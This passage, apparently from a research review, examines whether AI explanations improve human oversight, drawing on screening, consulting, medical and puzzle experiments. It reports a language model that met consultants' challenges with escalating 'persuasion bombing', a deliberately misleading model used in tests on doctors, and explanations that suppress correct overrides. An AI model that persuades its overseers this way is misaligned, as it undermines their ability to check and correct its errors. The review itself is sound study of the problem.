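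An explanation may also reveal that the adviser thinks differently from the user. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, people chose between advisers after reading their responses. They picked an adviser whose reasoning matched their values 10.1 percentage points more often than one whose recommendation matched them. Without the reasons, they would presumably have chosen the adviser that recommended what they wanted. But the difference shrank by 9.7 points when people chose advisers for new tasks, so disliking an adviser's reasons once may not stop people from using it again.

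Even a sound argument can make a correct answer less convincing when the answer needed no argument, as it did for Palta's raters. An experienced reviewer might likewise start to doubt an obvious decision that came with a three-sentence defence.

### Telling corrected distrust from persuasion

An explanation that corrects undue distrust should raise acceptance of right advice more than acceptance of wrong advice. An experiment in which the AI is always right, like the one with buildings, cannot test this, because any increase in acceptance looks like an improvement.

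Srinivasan and Thomason define total inappropriate reliance as the share of right advice that people reject plus the share of wrong advice they accept. Subtracting this total from 100% gives the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong advice. In their language-model experiment, the total fell from 83.5% to 68.2%, so the gap widened from 16.5 to 31.8 percentage points.

| What the researchers added | Rise in acceptance of right advice | Rise in acceptance of wrong advice | Gap before | Gap after |
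|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations matched to trust, science questions | not given | not given | 16.5 | 31.8 |
| Explanations for everyone, car prices | 4.7 | 2.3 | 9.9 | 12.3 |
| Separate verdicts that matched, car prices | 9.2 | 12.5 | 8.3 | 5.0 |

Only the explanations matched to trust widened the gap substantially, and Srinivasan and Thomason report no significance test for that experiment. With the simulated AI, total inappropriate reliance at moments of low trust also fell, by 9% to 38%, so supporting explanations passed the test there as well. With explanations of car prices, the gap widened, but the change could easily be due to chance. The matching verdicts failed the test. The chatbot that recommended funds also failed, because it moved people at least as far towards the worse fund as towards the better one.

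The sensitivity measure, d′, gives a similar result for the car explanations. It rises from about 0.27 to 0.35, which is still very poor discrimination.

The people judging car prices relied on the AI too little, so following it more, even blindly, would have helped them. But telling them the AI was right three times out of four might have helped as much, without giving them a reason to believe it when it was wrong.

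## Do the same effects appear in professional work?

Explanations can also make people less critical in professional work, but this has been studied less than in the laboratory, and the results vary more. When people screened funding applications, explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's doubtful rejections. In medicine, explanations have mostly not made doctors more accurate, though doctors in one recent experiment resisted wrong advice much better than laypeople did.

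### Screening applications at MIT Solve

The closest real counterparts to the university reviewer are the staff who screen applications at MIT Solve, a platform that connects social-impact startups with funding. Thousands of teams apply each year, and the staff reject about half before outside judges see the rest. *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, describes a preregistered field experiment on this first stage. The researchers randomly picked 48 of the 531 entries to a 2024 health equity challenge, and 228 people made 3,002 decisions to pass or reject them.

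Most of the 228 participants were students, although some press reports describe them all as experienced evaluators. Only 72 were MIT Solve staff, judges or affiliates, whom the researchers counted as experts. Another 113 were business undergraduates who took part for course credit, and 43 came from a leadership programme for students and recent graduates from low-income families.

Screeners had to reject a submission that failed any of five criteria. Three were largely factual: whether the product had reached the prototype stage, addressed the challenge and used technology. The other two, which MIT Solve's regular screeners considered subjective, were whether the application was complete and understandable, and whether it was good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time.

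The researchers had GPT-4 assess each submission against each criterion, using past decisions as examples. It wrote a rationale of about 200 words and gave a percentage chance of passing. The researchers treated any score below 75% as a recommendation to reject. They call this cutoff "somewhat arbitrary", and chose it because MIT Solve wanted to screen out more than half of its entries. The AI recommended that 20 of the 48 submissions go forward.

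Each person worked in two of three conditions: no AI advice, prediction-only advice, or advice with a narrative explanation for each criterion. Everyone could read the full application and open an AI-written summary of it, so even the condition without AI advice included some AI. A timer allowed two and a half minutes per submission. Five rationales of 200 words each come to about 1,000 words, which is more than most people can read in that time. Since people took about as long with explanations as without, any time they spent on the rationales left less for the application.

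### What the 19% compares

The best-known result comes from a later version of the paper. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports that screeners with AI were 19% more likely to align with its recommendations. Another 2025 abstract, which the blog Nexus of Ethics, Psychology, Morality, Philosophy and Health Care (2025) reproduces, shows that this means 19 percentage points. The figure compares people who had AI advice, with or without explanations, with people who had none, so it doesn't isolate the effect of explanations, which was much smaller.

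The early version breaks agreement down by what the AI recommended:

| AI's recommendation | Agreed without seeing it | Agreed, prediction-only advice | Agreed, advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject on a factual criterion | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Reject on a subjective criterion | 24% | 44% | 56% |
| All recommendations | 54% | 73% | 75% |

Explanations raised agreement with the AI by only two points overall. The increase was about 12 points when the AI rejected a submission on a subjective criterion (p = 0.006). Explanations made no detectable difference when it rejected one on a factual criterion (p = 0.689), and no difference when it recommended passing one.

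A screener can check an application for evidence of a prototype but can't verify in the same way whether an idea deserves a reviewer's time, so a fluent argument may have more influence on the second judgement. The results are consistent with this, but the experiment did not isolate it, because the AI's factual and subjective rejections concerned different submissions. Unaided screeners also disagreed with the AI far more often about the subjective rejections, so explanations had more opportunity to change screeners' minds in those cases.

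In the 2025 version, Lane and colleagues report that people followed the AI more when its narratives were persuasive and consistent across criteria. Consistency is weak evidence that the AI was right, because the same model wrote all five rationales from the same application. If it misunderstood the product, it could repeat the mistake in all of them. People judging used cars made a similar error when they took two matching verdicts from one AI as confirmation.

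### Productive overrides

The researchers also studied "productive overrides", in which a person correctly rejects a wrong recommendation. When there are only two possible decisions, this is the same as error recovery.

Co-author Charles Ayoubi says in *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox*, an ESSEC Knowledge podcast, that screeners who saw only the AI's predictions overrode 80% of its recommendations to reject submissions that experts had rated highly. Screeners who also saw explanations overrode only 40%.

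The drop is remarkable, but it probably comes from very few submissions. The early version's figures imply that, across all 28 recommendations to reject, people overrode the AI about 40% of the time without explanations and 35% with them. A 40-point drop on the good submissions would produce only a five-point drop overall if there were few of them: three or four, assuming explanations had no effect on the other rejections. About 20 people judged each submission in each condition, so the rates for these submissions may be fairly reliable, but one or two unusually convincing rationales could account for much of the difference.

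When the AI gave only its prediction, screeners overrode its rejections of good submissions about twice as often as its rejections in general. When it also gave explanations, they overrode both about equally often, so they had lost much of their ability to tell which rejections were wrong. If the result holds more widely, explanations weaken people's judgement as well as making them more likely to agree with the AI.

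The latest version of the paper concludes that "narratives suppress productive overrides by substituting persuasive text for independent verification" (quoted in Wright, 2026, *AI explanations may do more harm than good*). The early version offers only indirect support for the idea that explanations stopped people from checking. The researchers recorded mouse clicks for 208 of the screeners as a measure of engagement, and the number of clicks differed only marginally between the three conditions (p = 0.090). When the AI gave factual reasons for a rejection, screeners who clicked more were more likely to override it, relative to the pattern without AI. This could mean that careful checking exposed bad reasons, or that people who already disagreed went looking for support.

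### Whether decisions improved

No version of the paper found that explanations made decisions better than prediction-only advice did. The versions disagree about whether people with explanations did better than people without any AI:

- In the early version, which used outside judges' ratings of several aspects of quality, people with prediction-only advice chose better submissions than both other groups.
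- In the 2025 version, both groups with AI advice outperformed the group without it.
- In the latest version, prediction-only advice improved decisions and advice with explanations did not.

A change in how the researchers scored quality may explain the disagreement. According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, the latest version uses four experts' judgements to classify each decision as correct, a false positive (passing a submission the experts would reject) or a false negative (rejecting one they would pass). This is a reasonable standard for a screener whose job is to decide what experts should read, but it can't show which startups would have succeeded, and an unconventional idea might not impress the experts either.

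Explanations reduced false positives but substantially increased false negatives. Okoone reports that the researchers attribute this partly to negativity bias, the tendency to give bad news more weight than good. A rejection may also be easier to defend, since it commits nobody to spending money. A simpler possible cause of the difference in agreement is that unaided screeners already passed 78% of the submissions that the AI recommended passing, which left little room for explanations to increase agreement.

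Unaided screeners passed 68% of submissions, well above the roughly half that MIT Solve usually lets through. Screeners given prediction-only advice passed 62%, and those given explanations passed 57%, so rejecting more was not in itself a mistake. But wrongly rejecting a strong submission is harder to correct than passing a weak one, because outside judges review only the submissions that pass.

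MIT Solve's normal procedure offers some protection, because two people screen each submission independently and discuss it if they disagree. Ayoubi's figures suggest how explanations could weaken this protection. If each screener's chance of overriding a wrong rejection fell from 80% to 40%, the chance of both accepting the rejection would rise from 4% to 36%. They would not discuss those cases, because they would agree. The true figure could be higher than 36%, since both would read the same argument and might miss the same flaw.

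The experiment used real submissions and some of their usual judges, but it resembled a laboratory study in other ways. Participants worked in sessions of 60 to 90 minutes for either course credit or $15 to $20, and the money did not depend on their accuracy. MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* describes a tool the organisation later used, which sorted applications into "Pass", "Fail" and "To Review". This sorting could give people more time for uncertain cases, but it would do little to help a strong application that the AI confidently marked "Fail", unless staff also checked the applications in that category.

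### Consultants who argued with the AI

MIT Solve's screeners could only read the AI's reasons, but many professionals now use chatbots, which they can question when they doubt an answer. Randazzo, Joshi and colleagues studied what happened when management consultants did so (*Validating LLM Output?*, MIT Sloan Management Review, February 2026). The 244 participants worked for Boston Consulting Group and used a language model to recommend strategic decisions for a business.

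Some consultants checked facts, pointed out inconsistencies or told the model it was wrong. Skills4Good AI's *Is AI Persuasion Bombing You?* counts 132 such challenges and reports that the model responded to every one by arguing harder. One person could make several challenges, so at most 132 of the 244 consultants (54%) challenged the model, and the number may be much lower.

The researchers classified the model's replies by type of persuasion. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) lists appeals to credibility, logic and emotion, which match Aristotle's three means of persuasion. The model also overwhelmed consultants with data and analysis they had not asked for. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

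These categories describe the form of a reply, and good and bad replies can take the same form. Suppose a consultant questions a sales forecast that happens to be right. A helpful assistant would show its calculation and cite supporting figures, and a coder could reasonably label both as appeals to logic. To find out whether the model was defending its mistakes, we would need to know how it responded to challenges both when it was right and when it was wrong. If it did argue harder every time, the consultants could not have used its insistence to judge whether it was right.

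The study was also observational, because the consultants decided whether, when and how to challenge the model. Those who did may have been more skilled than the others or may have received worse answers, so the model's replies might not explain why their final recommendations were better or worse. The study had no comparison group whose challenges received a neutral reply. The experiment with causal-inference specialists is more informative about influence, because the method the AI favoured was chosen at random.

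Still, observation is enough to show that a common safeguard can go wrong. Organisations often expect professionals to validate an AI's output, and the easiest way to do so is to ask the AI itself. In these conversations, asking the AI produced more arguments from the source the consultants were trying to check. Co-author Hila Lifshitz goes further, saying in an MIT Sloan article that "the entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised". That would follow only if the arguments made consultants accept errors they would otherwise have rejected, and if the consultants had no other way of checking. They can avoid the problem by checking the output against the client's accounts instead.

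### Doctors and the white-box paradox

Medical researchers can measure accuracy more directly than researchers who study business ideas, because they can usually compare a doctor's answer with an established diagnosis. *Rams, hounds and white boxes* (2023), by Cabitza and colleagues, reports two such studies. In one, 12 radiologists judged 240 knee scans. In the other, 44 people with varying experience of reading heart traces judged 20 cases.

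AI support was useful in both, but explanations either had no effect or did harm. Cabitza and colleagues call this the white-box paradox. People often call an AI a black box when they cannot see how it works, and an explanation is supposed to turn it into a white box that they can use more safely.

Readers were also more accurate when they saw the AI's answer before giving their own than when they had to answer first. One possible reason is that people defend answers they have already given. In Campagner's analysis, the twelve knee radiologists rejected nearly all advice that contradicted their first answers. Seeing the AI's answer first presumably helps only if the AI is good enough to be worth following, because readers who are more open to its advice would also be more easily misled by a bad system.

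Explanations can appeal to doctors without helping them diagnose. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda and colleagues, 2023) studied 116 dermatologists using a system that marked the relevant part of a skin lesion and described its features in the terms dermatologists use. They trusted the system more and felt more confident than when it gave only a prediction, but their accuracy did not rise significantly.

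A larger trial, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, *JAMA*, 2023), tested whether image explanations help clinicians notice that an AI is biased. In the trial, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Some of the AI's predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and others from a deliberately biased one. The researchers randomly assigned about half the participants to see heatmaps with the predictions. When the model was biased, the heatmaps highlighted parts of the X-ray that were irrelevant to the diagnosis.

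| What clinicians saw | Change from their 73.0% accuracy without AI (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Standard AI, prediction only | +2.9 points (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard AI with heatmap | +4.4 points (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased AI, prediction only | −11.3 points (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased AI with heatmap | −9.1 points (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased AI made clinicians much less accurate, and heatmaps did not clearly reduce the harm. With the biased model, heatmaps raised accuracy by 2.3 points, but the true effect could be anything from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the trial does not rule out a useful benefit. It does suggest that clinicians will not reliably spot a bad reason just because they can see it, whereas readers of LIME's scores could tell when a classifier relied on the word "Posting". These clinicians were generalists, and a radiologist might have found the highlighting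 more obviously wrong. There was also no sign that heatmaps made clinicians accept more bad advice, so the trial supports only the milder half of the white-box paradox.

In the most informative recent experiment, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, Orson Xu, Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues tested laypeople and primary care clinicians on images of skin diseases. Participants saw an AI's prediction alone or with one of several kinds of explanation, including prose from a language model and pictures of similar cases (Zewe, 2026, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*).

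DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports the same pattern in laypeople. A language model's explanation raised their accuracy by 13.4% when the AI was right, more than the prediction alone or similar images did. When the AI was wrong, the explanation lowered their accuracy by 21.1%, compared with 14.6% for the prediction alone. Explanations also often made them more confident in their answers, whether or not the AI was right.

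Laypeople also found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. Readers can check the picture for a specific feature, such as a raised white border on the lesion, but they cannot use it to disprove a general remark that the lesion's appearance is consistent with the diagnosis.

Wrong advice did not mislead clinicians in the same way. Their accuracy improved by 25.8% with prediction-only advice and by 17.7% when they also had the language model's explanation. The difference was not statistically significant, so it does not establish that the explanations harmed them. But the explanations did make clinicians' confidence a better guide to whether they were right. This could matter in practice, because a family doctor who knows when to be unsure can send the patient to a dermatologist. The experiment asked only for a diagnosis, so it did not test whether clinicians would have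 made better referrals.

### Does expertise protect people?

Experts seem likely to be harder to mislead. They can check advice faster and are more likely to reach the right answer when they do, so they gain more from checking. They can also compare the AI's judgement with their own. The skin-disease experiment supports this view, as does Morrison's bird-identification experiment, in which wrong explanations mainly misled people who knew little about birds.

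Other comparisons found that expertise gave little or no protection. At MIT Solve, AI advice affected experts and non-experts about equally, including when the AI explained its rejections on subjective grounds. The one difference was that non-experts were influenced more when the AI recommended passing a submission and explained why. Among neurocritical care doctors who talked to a model that was trying to mislead them, those with more experience had no clear advantage.

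The studies defined expertise differently. Lane and colleagues classified people by their connection to MIT Solve, so a sponsor's representative could count as an expert without knowing anything about health technology, while a student who had worked in a clinic would not. Staff knew how MIT Solve usually applied its criteria, and the domain experts were somewhat more consistent with one another when they had no AI advice or saw only a prediction, but this doesn't show that they could spot a promising startup. Comparisons between 72 experts and 156 others may also be too imprecise to detect a modest difference, especially within one type of recommendation.

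The two groups of doctors also faced different tasks. In the skin-disease experiment, clinicians could compare the AI's answer with the image, and the AI did not adapt its arguments to their objections. The neurocritical care doctors had to resist an adviser that responded to every doubt with another argument. That is probably harder than resisting an ordinary mistake, so a doctor's success at resisting ordinary mistakes is weak evidence that they could resist such an adviser.

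Expertise can also lead people to reject good advice, as the knee radiologists did. In the skin-disease experiment, clinicians benefited from the AI's help without being misled by its errors, which is better evidence of expertise than simply resisting its advice.

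## Why does an explanation help in one use and harm in another?

The same kind of explanation can help people catch an AI's errors on one task and do nothing for them on another. In a single project, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration*) found that a language model's written reasons helped people with verbal logic questions but not with picture puzzles. The best account of the difference is that the reasons made wrong answers easy to spot in the logic questions but not in the puzzles, but the experiments differed in too many other ways to confirm this.

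### Picture puzzles and logic questions

Each puzzle, like those in some intelligence tests, showed a grid of shapes with one panel missing. People had to work out the rule and pick the missing panel from eight options. In the first study, 27 people answered up to 16 puzzles in three steps: alone, after seeing an AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation of that answer. For one block of puzzles, the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the answer and explained it in prose. For the other, the image model DCNet gave the answer, and the explanation was a heatmap.

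| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The AI's answer raised accuracy by almost 13 points. The explanation did not raise accuracy further (p = 0.96), but it made people more confident (p = 0.010). Confidence rose by only a fifth of a point, and part of that rise may have come from seeing the puzzle a third time.

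The main problem here was undue distrust of the AI rather than overreliance. The researchers had told people that the AI was right about 76% of the time, yet fewer than half of people's final answers to the puzzles were right. They adopted the AI's answer 82% of the time when they had been least confident in their own, and 36% of the time when they had been most confident. An explanation that reduced this distrust could have improved their accuracy considerably.

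In the second study, 100 people in five groups of 20 each attempted ten puzzles. Those who worked alone got 24.6% right. The other four groups saw AI answers that were right on six of the ten puzzles. They scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences between these groups. In a third study, 80 people answered ten logic questions from the American law-school admission test and saw answers from ChatGPT-5 that were also right on six of the ten. The table shows two of the puzzle groups and all four logic groups.

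| What people saw with the AI's answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Error recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles: written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles: probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Logic: nothing more | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic: probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Logic: explanation by human experts | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
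| Logic: explanation by the language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Since the AI was right 60% of the time, accuracy is 0.6 × agreement + 0.4 × error recovery. This gives 53.5 + 19.0 = 72.5 for the model's explanations of logic questions and 50.5 + 6.5 = 57.0 for its explanations of puzzles. The group that saw puzzle explanations agreed with right answers more often than the group that saw probabilities, but missed so many more errors that its overall accuracy was lower.

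On the puzzles, people with written explanations caught errors in 13 of 80 chances, and people with probabilities caught them in 30 of 80. With so few chances per group, this gap is uncertain, and the differences in error recovery across all four groups with AI help fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055).

The logic result is stronger. People who read the model's explanations were significantly more accurate than each of the other three groups, and were the only group to beat the AI's own 60%. Nobody answered the logic questions without help, so we don't know whether they would also beat unaided people, which complementary performance requires. More than half of the AI's errors still went uncorrected. Cohen and colleagues also report that error recovery differed significantly between the groups, but they give the same test result as for accuracy, to two decimal places, so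 one of the two is probably a copying mistake.

### What changed along with the task

Cohen and colleagues conclude that designers should match the form of support to the task. But the model and the explanations changed along with the task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet explained the puzzles, and ChatGPT-5, a later model from another company, explained the logic questions.

The puzzle groups also saw different puzzles. To keep the AI's accuracy at 60%, the researchers chose ten puzzles for each form of support, based on which ones the model behind it had got right and wrong. People with written explanations therefore had to catch Claude's mistakes, while people with probabilities had to catch DCNet's. If Claude tended to fail on puzzles that people also find hard, the people reading its explanations would have corrected fewer errors whatever the explanations said.

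The instructions to ChatGPT-5 may matter most. The researchers asked it for one or two sentences about each of the four options and showed people the unedited text. Someone who received a wrong recommendation could therefore also read about the right option. Most of the narrative explanations in earlier experiments, by contrast, gave reasons only for the recommended answer.

A verbal task isn't enough for explanations to help. The expert-written explanations came from Bansal's experiment, where they had failed to improve decisions, and here they left people 17 points less accurate than the model's explanations did. Both sets were short prose about law-school questions, so something in the explanations themselves must have made much of the difference.

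An earlier version of the paper made bolder claims. It described a "persuasion paradox", in which explanations make people more confident and more reliant on the AI without improving their decisions, and sometimes make those decisions worse. It also recommended "selective automation" as a promising direction. Under this policy, the AI decides whenever its top option leads the next by more than ten percentage points, and the person decides otherwise. The researchers calculated that the policy would have scored 69.5% on the puzzles, based on the answers of the 20 people who had seen probabilities, but they didn't test it with anyone. The current version is more cautious, which suits groups of 20 people much better. It treats the 69.5% score as a reference point, states that the puzzle groups did not differ significantly, and has the subtitle "Different Strategies for Different Tasks".

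### Can the reader check the answer?

The earlier version also suggested why the tasks differed. People solve picture puzzles by holding shapes and positions in mind, so they have to turn each sentence of a written explanation back into an image before comparing it with the grid, whereas a logic question is already in words. On this account, written explanations took more effort to check on the puzzles than on the logic questions, much as written directions took more effort to check than a highlighted route in the maze studies.

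Fok makes checking the centre of a general theory: an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. The idea comes from research on groups of people. Psychologists found that groups do well on problems where a member who has the right answer can demonstrate it to the rest. Demonstration has four requirements:

- The group shares a system of words or mathematics in which to state the problem.
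- The problem contains enough information to determine the answer.
- Members who could not find the answer can recognise it when they see it.
- The member who has it has the ability, motivation and time to show it to them.

A logic question can meet all four conditions when an AI takes the place of the member who has the answer. A prediction that a borrower will default fails the second condition because the loan application does not contain enough information to determine what the borrower will do, and no explanation can supply the missing information.

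Some problems in computer science are slow to solve but quick to check. It may take an enormous search to colour the points of a large network with three colours so that no two linked points match, but anyone can check a finished colouring by looking at each link once. For a checkable decision, an explanation serves the same purpose as the finished colouring.

An explanation may let the reader confirm a correct answer but not rule out a wrong one. If the AI says that a maze has a way out and draws a route through a wall, the reader knows that the route is bad but not whether another exists. The explanation also has to fit the question. Fok imagines a maze with three exits, where the task is to find the nearest. Drawing the route to the recommended exit hardly helps, because it doesn't show how far away the other two are. Drawing the shortest route to each exit would let the reader compare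 them. This was a prediction that nobody had tested at the time. ChatGPT-5's comments on all four options in the logic study look like a verbal version of the three routes, and they produced the result that the theory predicts.

The theory also fits the older experiments well, perhaps too well. Fok lists 29 comparisons from published studies. In 24 of them, the explanation did not let people verify the answer. In 21 of those 24, people and AI together failed to beat the better of the two alone. In the other three they succeeded, but they also succeeded when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The explanation did allow verification in the remaining five comparisons, which covered mazes, trivia questions, questions answered from Wikipedia and two kinds of multiple-choice test. In all five, people and AI together beat the better of the two alone.

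But Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification. They count some written reasons as verifiable and others as not, and they put Bansal's reasons for law-school answers in the second group, although a careful reader can work through the arguments. Without an independent measure, a defender of the theory could call any explanation that worked checkable. Researchers could avoid this by first measuring how quickly and accurately people judge an answer with the explanation in front of them, then testing whether the explanation improves decisions.

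The layout of an explanation can change how hard it is to check, even when the content stays the same. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) argues that reasoning is usually shown as continuous text, so readers must keep track of facts, inferences and intermediate conclusions all at once. This may be one reason people in other experiments so often missed gaps and contradictions in a model's reasoning.

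### Explanations in visual inspection

Inspection work offers a test of the theory outside puzzles, with professionals doing tasks close to their own jobs. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) compared explained AI advice with unexplained advice in two settings and found that explanations improved performance. In one, people looked for faulty products in an exact copy of an inspection task at the manufacturer Siemens. In the other, radiologists looked for lung lesions in chest X-rays, making 5,650 assessments.

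We would expect this if checking matters. When an AI marks a spot on a product as a scratch, the inspector can look and see whether it is one. A radiologist can do much the same with a suspected lesion. But in the *JAMA* trial, clinicians had to judge why a patient's breathing had failed. A highlighted patch of lung doesn't show whether the cause is pneumonia or heart failure, and heatmaps did not clearly help in that trial. The readers also differed, since the trial's clinicians were generalists.

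The benefit may also arise because a mark on an image helps people find a defect they would have overlooked. The mark would then be more an aid to searching than a check on the AI. That would still be useful, but it would not help when the AI misses a defect and marks nothing, or marks the wrong place and draws the inspector's attention away from the defect.

### How often the AI is right

If people can check answers perfectly, even a poor AI improves their accuracy. Fok illustrates this with two people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 categories. Avery is right 80% of the time, Blake 50% and the AI 10%. Both accept the AI's answer when it is right and otherwise answer for themselves, so its errors don't lower their scores. Avery's accuracy rises to 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82%, and Blake's to 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.50 = 55%.

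When people can't check an AI's advice, its accuracy decides whether explanations help. *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates the gains and losses from an experiment with 257 medical students. Each student read 15 descriptions of patients and divided 100 percentage points among five possible medicines, before and after seeing advice from GPT-4o. The advice was right 73.4% of the time. Half the students also saw the model's medical reasoning, which discussed test results and the merits of the drugs. The table shows the average probability students assigned to the right medicine after seeing the advice.

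| | Advice only | Advice with explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 points |
| AI wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 points |

When the gains and losses are weighted by how often the AI was right, the explanations produced a net gain of 3.3 points. With gains and losses of this size, they would raise the average if the AI was right more than about 44% of the time.

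Most of the harm from explanations fell on students who had started out right and could have corrected the AI. When these students received wrong advice, they ended up assigning the right medicine a probability of 35.7% without an explanation and 21.3% with one. Most of the benefit went to students who had started out wrong and received right advice. The probability they assigned to the right medicine rose from 74.6% without an explanation to 88.4% with one.

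Khanna and colleagues blame the harm on explanations that sound equally good whether the advice is right or wrong. To measure excessive reliance, they worked out how accurate the AI would have to be to justify the students' changes of mind. When the AI was right, students with explanations behaved as if its accuracy were 88.2%, which is 15.2 points too high. The figure for students without explanations was already 10.9 points too high, so the explanations added only 4.3 points, although the paper's summary presents the full 15.2 as the effect of explained advice.

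The paper also warns that explanations do more harm when the AI gives probabilities, such as "70% B, 30% A", than when it names one medicine. When the advice was wrong, the loss was 6.6 points with probabilities and 3.1 points with one named medicine. Judging by the standard errors, chance could easily produce a gap that size, but there is no sign that probabilities protected readers from a convincing explanation.

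Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller trial with 111 novice medical students, reported in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*. Misleading explanations made the students less accurate at diagnosis, while correct ones brought no significant improvement over having no explanation. If correct explanations really brought no benefit, showing explanations to these students would do net harm unless the AI were always right. The 44% figure, which comes from a single experiment, therefore shouldn't be used as a general rule.

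A reader's knowledge matters because it determines what they can check. This fits the contrast between doctors and laypeople in the skin-disease experiment by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025). Xu told Zewe that the people who stand to gain most from AI are often the ones it most easily misleads. That is a problem for any plan to give explanations mainly to beginners.

Time probably matters in the same way, because a reader with two minutes cannot do a check that takes five. When readers are rushed, an explanation that would otherwise help them may only reassure them, as it may have done for the hurried screeners at MIT Solve.

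### Showing explanations only when the AI is confident

If explanations do harm when the AI is wrong, a system could withhold them when the AI is unsure. Khanna and colleagues estimate from their results that explaining only when the AI's confidence is high would produce a gain of 4.4 points, compared with 3.3 from always explaining.

The two figures aren't comparable, because the 4.4 points are the average gain in only the 52% of cases that get an explanation. The other 48%, the low-confidence cases, would get none and so gain nothing. Over all cases the policy gains 0.52 × 4.4, or about 2.3 points, which is a point less than always explaining. That difference implies that explanations also helped in the low-confidence cases, by roughly two points on average.

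The paper's other proposal, to explain only to less able students, has the same flaw. Its reported gain of 4.7 points applies to half the students, so the average gain across all students is about 2.4 points. The estimates of money saved are also wrong. The paper reports savings of $1.82 billion from a 3.3-point gain over 500 million diagnoses at $11,000 per error, but multiplying those figures gives about $180 billion.

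Withholding explanations can still be the better policy. The 44% threshold assumes that gains and losses matter equally, and it rises to 70% if a loss counts three times as much as a gain. Showing explanations selectively is better than always showing them only if the AI's confidence can be used to identify a group of cases below the threshold.

GPT-4o's confidence could not show when to withhold explanations in this experiment, because its accuracy was above both thresholds in the high-confidence cases (74.4%) and, by implication, in the rest (about 72%). *AI Transparency Paradox*, an earlier draft by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, gave quite different figures for the same students. It reported 91% accuracy in the high-confidence cases, which made up 45% of the total, implying about 59% in the others. On those figures, a hospital that considered being misled three times as bad would do better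 to withhold explanations when the AI was unsure, so the decision depends on which version's accuracy figures are right.

Other models' confidence may be more informative. In the studies by Cohen and colleagues, the image model's probabilities were spread over several options and followed its accuracy fairly closely. But according to the earlier version of their paper, ChatGPT-5 usually gave its chosen answer a very high probability whether it was right or wrong. Anyone who wants to display explanations selectively should first check how well the model's confidence predicts its errors on that task.

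They should also test the policy on real users, which nobody did here. The estimates assume that people who sometimes get explanations would treat unexplained advice the same way as people who never get explanations. But a doctor might take a missing explanation as a sign that the AI is unsure and look harder at the case, which could make the policy work better than estimated.

### Audit, learning and appeal

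Many explanations that fail to improve single decisions are useful for other purposes. An auditor checking whether a screening system is fair can gather feature scores for 10,000 applications and see whether postcode keeps lowering the result, without having to judge any one application in two minutes. No single set of scores has to prove a recommendation right or wrong, but the scores do have to be faithful, since a fluent paragraph that never mentions postcode would hide the problem. LIME's feature scores exposed the classifier that relied on "Posting" and "Host". Fok, who doubts that most explanations help with individual decisions, thinks they may be better suited to debugging, audits and finding new knowledge.

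Explanations can also help people learn. Most arguments for transparency in medicine concern what patients are owed, but *Critical Engagement* argues that it can also help practitioners improve their work. A doctor who learns which features of a scan the system found informative may read later scans better without it. The right test is then how well people do once the AI is gone. An explanation could improve their later performance while barely changing today's decision, or make them copy the AI more accurately without helping them later. The explanation also has to be correct, because people can absorb bad reasons along with right answers, as Spitzer's novices seem to have done.

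Sometimes an organisation wants explanations because they persuade. Fok points out that when an AI outperforms people but the rules require a person to decide, explanations can bring the person's decisions closer to the AI's. That may improve the results, but it weakens the case for calling the arrangement oversight. In *Reflection Machines*, Haselager, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2023) warn that people in this position may end up formally approving decisions without genuine reflection.

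The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, deals with oversight and appeal in separate articles. Article 14 requires that people who oversee high-risk systems, including those used for university admissions, be able to interpret the system's output and to disregard or override it. In the draft that Haselager and colleagues quote, overseers should also "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on it. Haselager and colleagues object that such laws draw on legal and philosophical ideas but take no explicit account of how people make decisions. The experiments support this objection, since people can know about an AI's limits and still give way to its reasons, as the participants in Chen's hiring experiment did.

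Article 86 gives people the right to a clear and meaningful explanation when an organisation bases a decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on them on the output of a listed high-risk system. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right goes further than Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, which covers decisions based solely on automated processing. A rejected applicant may have no claim under Article 22 if a reviewer formally made the decision, even if the reviewer only glanced at the file.

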